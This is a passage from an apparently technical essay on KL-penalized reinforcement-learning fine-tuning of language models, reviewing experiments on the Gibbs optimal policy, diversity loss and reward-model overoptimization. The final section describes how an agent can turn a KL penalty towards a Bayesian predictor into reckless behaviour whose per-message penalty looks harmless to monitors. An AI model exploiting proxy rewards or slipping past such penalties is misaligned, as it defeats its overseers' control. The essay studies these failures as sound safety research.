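Another reply is that developers can keep collecting feedback. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly estimates the reward, samples an action from the resulting Gibbs policy, and observes a noisy but unbiased reward for it. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy never makes an action much rarer than π0 does, so the learner keeps testing every action and corrects its mistakes. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only about as fast as (log T)². But the bound on this shortfall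 contains the factor exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues find that when the penalty is weak, deliberately exploring uncertain actions gives a better bound.

These replies assume that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one and that the feedback is right on average. In the flattery example, feedback from readers who enjoy flattery would support a reward of 2 for C. Pessimism would not correct this reward, because the estimate would become more certain with every comparison, and further rounds of feedback would only reinforce C's ranking as best.

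## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

The argument for π* matters in practice only if training produces something close to π* and people want the policies that are close to it. Experiments can test both conditions, but they cannot show that updates ought to be sequentially coherent or that preferences ought to satisfy separability. Those are claims about how one should update and choose, so a high score on a mathematics test is not evidence for or against them.

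### Methods that share a target on paper

Fan compared proximal policy optimization (PPO) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. If both methods approximate the same Gibbs policy, we might expect them to change the model in the same way. Fan measured the cosine similarity of their parameter updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the sampled responses came from a distribution anchored to the reference model, the similarity rounded to 1.000 in all three runs. Without the anchor, it ranged from 0.107 to 0.358.

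The agreement between PPO and GRPO is weaker evidence about π* than it looks. PPO limits an update only once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples. Until then it follows nearly the same formula as GRPO, so the two would probably agree even if neither was moving toward π*. Fan also tested reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sampled responses, each weighted by exp(r/β). This method comes directly from the Gibbs formula, yet its updates had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with GRPO's in the anchored setting. Two methods can reach the same policy even if their first updates point in different directions, so the low similarity isn't evidence against a common target. Fan measured the updates only in the model's last two layers.

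In a separate test on 256 mathematics problems after training, a reward-weighted method solved 106, ordinary supervised fine-tuning 100 and GRPO 97, while the starting model solved 91. Each method was trained only once, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The methods would score similarly if they had reached the same policy, but supervised fine-tuning did about as well without weighting answers by reward, so the similar scores are weak evidence of a shared policy.

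Another of Fan's experiments shows how training can miss π* altogether. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and the model's thinking mode on, 99.2% of the groups of sampled responses had identical rewards, so there was nothing to learn from comparing responses within those groups. Turning thinking off and doubling the limit cut this share to 60.2%. The model can learn only from the responses sampled in training, even though the formula for π* covers every response that the reference could give.

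### Measuring the distance from the optimum

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use a more direct test. They define the adjusted reward of a response as

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

For the optimal policy, this is the same for every response. In the running example, with π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, it is 0.768 for A, B and C alike. For the chi-squared policy (0.300, 0.450, 0.250), it is 0.693, 0.595 and 1.084, so C is too rare. Zhang and Zhang then show that, for responses drawn from π itself,

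β · log( average of exp(adjusted reward/β) ) − (average adjusted reward)

equals β · KL(π‖π*), the exact shortfall from the best attainable objective. The chi-squared policy falls short by 0.021.

Developers could estimate the distance for a real model, because the calculation requires only the rewards of the responses and their probabilities under the two models, not the normalizing constant Z. However, the estimate would tend to be too low. Zhang and Zhang prove that small groups understate the quantity on average, and a sample won't include a good response that the policy has stopped giving. For example, if a policy almost always answered A, all eight adjusted rewards in a group of eight would usually be equal, so the policy would look nearly perfect even though its objective is about 1.28 below the optimum.

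Zhang and Zhang use the expression as a training loss and call the method GGPO. They compare it with GRPO and AGRO. AGRO, the method from *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, penalizes the variance of the same adjusted reward. They train the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with a 0/1 checker, β = 0.01, eight responses per prompt and 8,000 updates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five sets of test problems, with every problem weighted equally.

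| Method | Reference fixed | Reset every 320 updates | Reset every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64 | 42.48 | 42.40 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 43.86 | 45.07 |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 44.96 | 46.58 |

The entries for GRPO with a fixed reference, and for AGRO and GGPO with the most frequent resets, are averages over three runs. Runs of the same method differed little. The other entries come from single runs.

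With a fixed reference, AGRO and GGPO have the same π*, but their scores differ by 8.5 points, so the two trained policies cannot both be close to it, and neither is. When rewards are 0 or 1, π* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 × 10^43 for β = 0.01. It would therefore solve practically every problem that the base model has any realistic chance of solving. Zhang and Zhang report that the base model solves 62.7% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts, so π* would score at least about 63%. The test problems were not used in training, so part of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize, and the trained policies could be closer to π* on the training problems. But users also bring new problems, and on those the trained policies are far from the policy that the coherence argument supports.

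The 13.6 points that GGPO gained from resetting the reference must also come mainly from a change in how the policy is updated during training, rather than from a better target. If every round had reached its optimum, fifty rounds at β = 0.01 would be equivalent to one round at β = 0.0002. Lowering the temperature this way cannot add much, because π* already solves nearly everything within reach at β = 0.01. GGPO's update formula suggests how resets help. When β is small, GGPO gives more weight to the correct responses whose probability has grown least since the last reset. If log(π/π0) differs by 5 between two correct responses in a group, their weights differ by a factor of 148, and one of them is practically ignored. A reset returns all these differences to zero, so correct responses count equally again.

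On the 4-billion-parameter model, GGPO with resets scored 57.0%, AGRO 55.8% and GRPO 55.5%, in one run each. These are good results for a method derived from the Gibbs policy, but the fixed-reference column shows that the derivation alone does not guarantee them.

### Whether the exponential itself matters

The sampler of Hwang and colleagues is designed to draw from π* directly, without training. Most of their scores are for the best of 15 attempts, which is not a draw from π*. In the running example, keeping the best of 15 responses from π0 would give C 79% of the time, more than twice its probability under π*. In a simulated science laboratory, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.250 with a single attempt, 0.616 with the best of 15 ordinary attempts, and 0.673 with the best of 15 from the sampler, so most of the improvement came from selecting the best of 15 attempts.

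In the crafting game, GPT-5.1 did worse with the sampler (0.790) than with 15 ordinary attempts (0.889). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a strong model leaves little room for improvement and produces attempts too alike for the sampler to learn which are promising. On the science tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the sampler needed 25 attempts to beat the published score of a GRPO-trained version. These experiments support using the sampler to find high-reward attempts, but they are much weaker evidence of how good a policy π* is for someone who sees only one response.

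De Vries and colleagues train a language model without exponential weights. Their method draws small groups from a store of recent attempts and trains the model to imitate the best attempts in each group. If it keeps the better of two attempts each time, the best attempt in the store gets twice the average weight, the median attempt gets the average weight, and the worst gets none, regardless of how much their rewards differ. De Vries and colleagues report that the method matches GRPO and PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on answering questions with a search engine. Good scores on such tasks are therefore not evidence that the Gibbs form is needed.

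*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the Gibbs form earlier, in the supervised fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning pushes all the probability towards the next token of a demonstration. GIFT instead multiplies the odds of that token by a fixed factor and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.55% on six tests of mathematics and coding with GIFT and 55.06% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 39.07% and 34.12%. Knowledge distillation, another way to soften the training target, trailed GIFT by more than four points on both models even after tuning. This is fairly good evidence that preserving the base model's odds during fine-tuning helps, though it concerns the starting point of reinforcement learning and not its optimum.

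Such a result is also hard to attribute to the KL penalty in particular. When rewards take only two values, the optimum under half the chi-squared divergence also raises the probabilities of all rewarded responses by one factor and lowers the rest by another. On any single prompt, this optimum equals a Gibbs policy with some other temperature, so distinguishing the two penalties requires comparing prompts. With β = 1, the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72 on every prompt. The chi-squared penalty multiplies them by 2.1 where the reference policy is right 10% of the time and by 3 where it is right half the time. Developers could check a trained model for this pattern, but not at β = 0.01, where the optimal error rate under either penalty is zero or too small to measure.

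### Loss of diversity

The KL penalty should keep a model from collapsing onto one response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes π* as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy. If a fine-tuned model gives only one of several equally rewarded solutions that the reference gave equally often, training has not reached π*.

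The target itself can be narrow, though, if the rewards are slightly unequal. Suppose two responses are equally common under π0 and have rewards of 1.00 and 0.95. At β = 0.01, the first is 148 times as likely as the second under π*. Training that brings the model closer to π* would then make its responses less varied.

For a 0/1 reward, one can separate loss of diversity from other departures. Let a be the probability that π answers correctly, and a* the same probability for π*. Write π⁺ for the policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled, and π⁻ for the policy restricted to wrong ones. Because π* keeps the reference odds within each group,

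KL(π‖π*) = KL(a‖a*) + a · KL(π⁺‖π0⁺) + (1 − a) · KL(π⁻‖π0⁻)

where the first term compares only the two probabilities of being right. The middle term measures the change in the mix of correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) recommends penalizing this kind of change alone. It argues that a model's entropy, the usual measure of how varied its output is, naturally falls when the model stops giving wrong answers, so a fall need not mean that correct answers have become less varied. On several sets of mathematics problems, the restricted penalty gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. The ordinary penalty also resists the shift from wrong answers to right ones, which nobody wants to prevent when the checker is reliable.

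The objective does little to preserve the middle term when β is small. Suppose the reference gives two correct solutions equally often, so π* gives each about half the time. A policy that always gives the first solution and never gives the second is just as accurate, and its objective is only β · log 2 lower. At β = 0.01 the difference is 0.007, about the same as losing 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. At the coefficient of 0.0001 used in *Scaling Up RL*, the difference is 0.00007.

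*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. It argues that GRPO and related methods minimize KL(π‖π*), which averages over π's own responses and so barely penalizes π for dropping a solution. KL(π*‖π) would be infinite in that case, but computing it requires samples from π*, which are hard to get. Fan describes reinforcement learning as an approximation to KL(π*‖π), whereas the identity for J, which Korbak and colleagues also derive, contains KL(π‖π*). Both divergences are zero only when π = π*, so the direction matters when a model cannot represent π* or training stops early. The experiments above suggest that training usually stops before π reaches π*.

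The practical benefit of the KL penalty seems to depend on the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, using theory and planning experiments, that diversity keeps falling without a KL term. Adding the term preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy. The term improves generalization if the base model is already capable, but may limit improvement in a weak one. The coherence argument supports π* in both cases because it applies to any reference policy.

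Fine-tuning does not necessarily narrow the range of problems that a model can solve. In one run, Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GGPO and resets. It solved 73.9% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 62.7% for the base model and 69.4% for the better of the other two methods. Its entropy also stayed higher during training than with either of those methods. The share of problems solved does not measure how varied the solutions to each problem are, but a severe collapse in variety would probably have lowered it.

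### Whether the penalty protects the true value

Accuracy is a fairly good measure of whether a policy does what people want when there is a reliable checker, but experiments with a reward model need some other measure of true value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from the reference. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

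They also varied the KL penalty. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance from the reference, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that distance. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping the training earlier. This bears on the case for π*, because no policy at the same KL distance from π0 has a higher expected proxy reward than a Gibbs policy. The penalty apparently moved the policies closer to that optimum without measurably improving their gold reward for the same KL distance.

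The gold model is itself a learned scorer and may make some of the same errors as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding on the penalty could be sensitive to the training settings, and their models date from 2022. Still, the experiment's results agree with the calculations for a partly wrong reward, in which KL distance poorly predicted how much damage an error could do.

Developers of recent reasoning models have mostly loosened the penalty or changed its reference policy. NVIDIA combined a very small coefficient with occasional resets of the reference, and Zhang and Zhang note that Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 also updates its reference during training. In their table, resetting the reference changed GRPO's score by less than 0.3 points, which suggests that a weak penalty may hardly matter for some methods. The same change was worth 3.6 points for AGRO and 13.6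 for GGPO. *Target Policy Optimization*, however, reports that the penalty was useful for GRPO when rewards were rare. The penalty's effect varies with the algorithm and the task, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

These newer experiments train models on a checker's verdicts and test them on other problems with checkable answers. They therefore measure how well the training generalizes and cannot settle the question that Gao and colleagues asked. A KL penalty that contributes nothing in these experiments might still be valuable where a model can earn a high reward for bad answers.

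### When the reference is a Bayesian predictor

The belief reading of π* requires the reference policy to be a real predictive distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a policy is not the safest one to stay close to. They consider an advanced agent with a KL penalty towards a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, such as that of a careful person, and use algorithmic information theory to show that the penalty does not reliably control such an agent's behavior.

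This can happen in a simplified case where a Bayesian predictor, uncertain how the trusted person behaves, averages over several hypotheses. It gives probability one in a million to the hypothesis that she is reckless in some particular way. An agent that always acts on this hypothesis has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, however long it continues. The first few reckless steps raise the probability of the hypothesis, so the predictor assigns high probability to more such steps, and these add almost nothing to the penalty.

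The reward has no such limit. If recklessness earns an extra 0.02 per message and β = 1, then over 100 messages the extra reward is 2, and the Gibbs policy is reckless with probability below one in 100,000. Over 1,000 messages the extra reward is 20, and the probability is 99.8%. The average penalty per message is only about 0.014, which would look harmless to anyone monitoring it. If the reference had been the trusted person's own policy and she was never reckless, the penalty for recklessness would have been infinite.

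Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that their theorem is plausibly relevant in practice. They say the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, so the experiment supports the concern but does not confirm the prediction. A language model is also not an exact Bayesian predictor, and nobody knows what probability it assigns to hypotheses of this kind.

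As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the KL penalty, even a small chance that the trusted person would take an action limits the penalty for taking it, whereas the new principle treats a chance that she wouldn't as a reason to avoid it. The proposal is theoretical, and it gives up on keeping the agent close to the predictor's best estimate, which is the natural prior if π* is to be read as a belief. Openness to unlikely hypotheses is desirable in a prior, but the agent exploits it.
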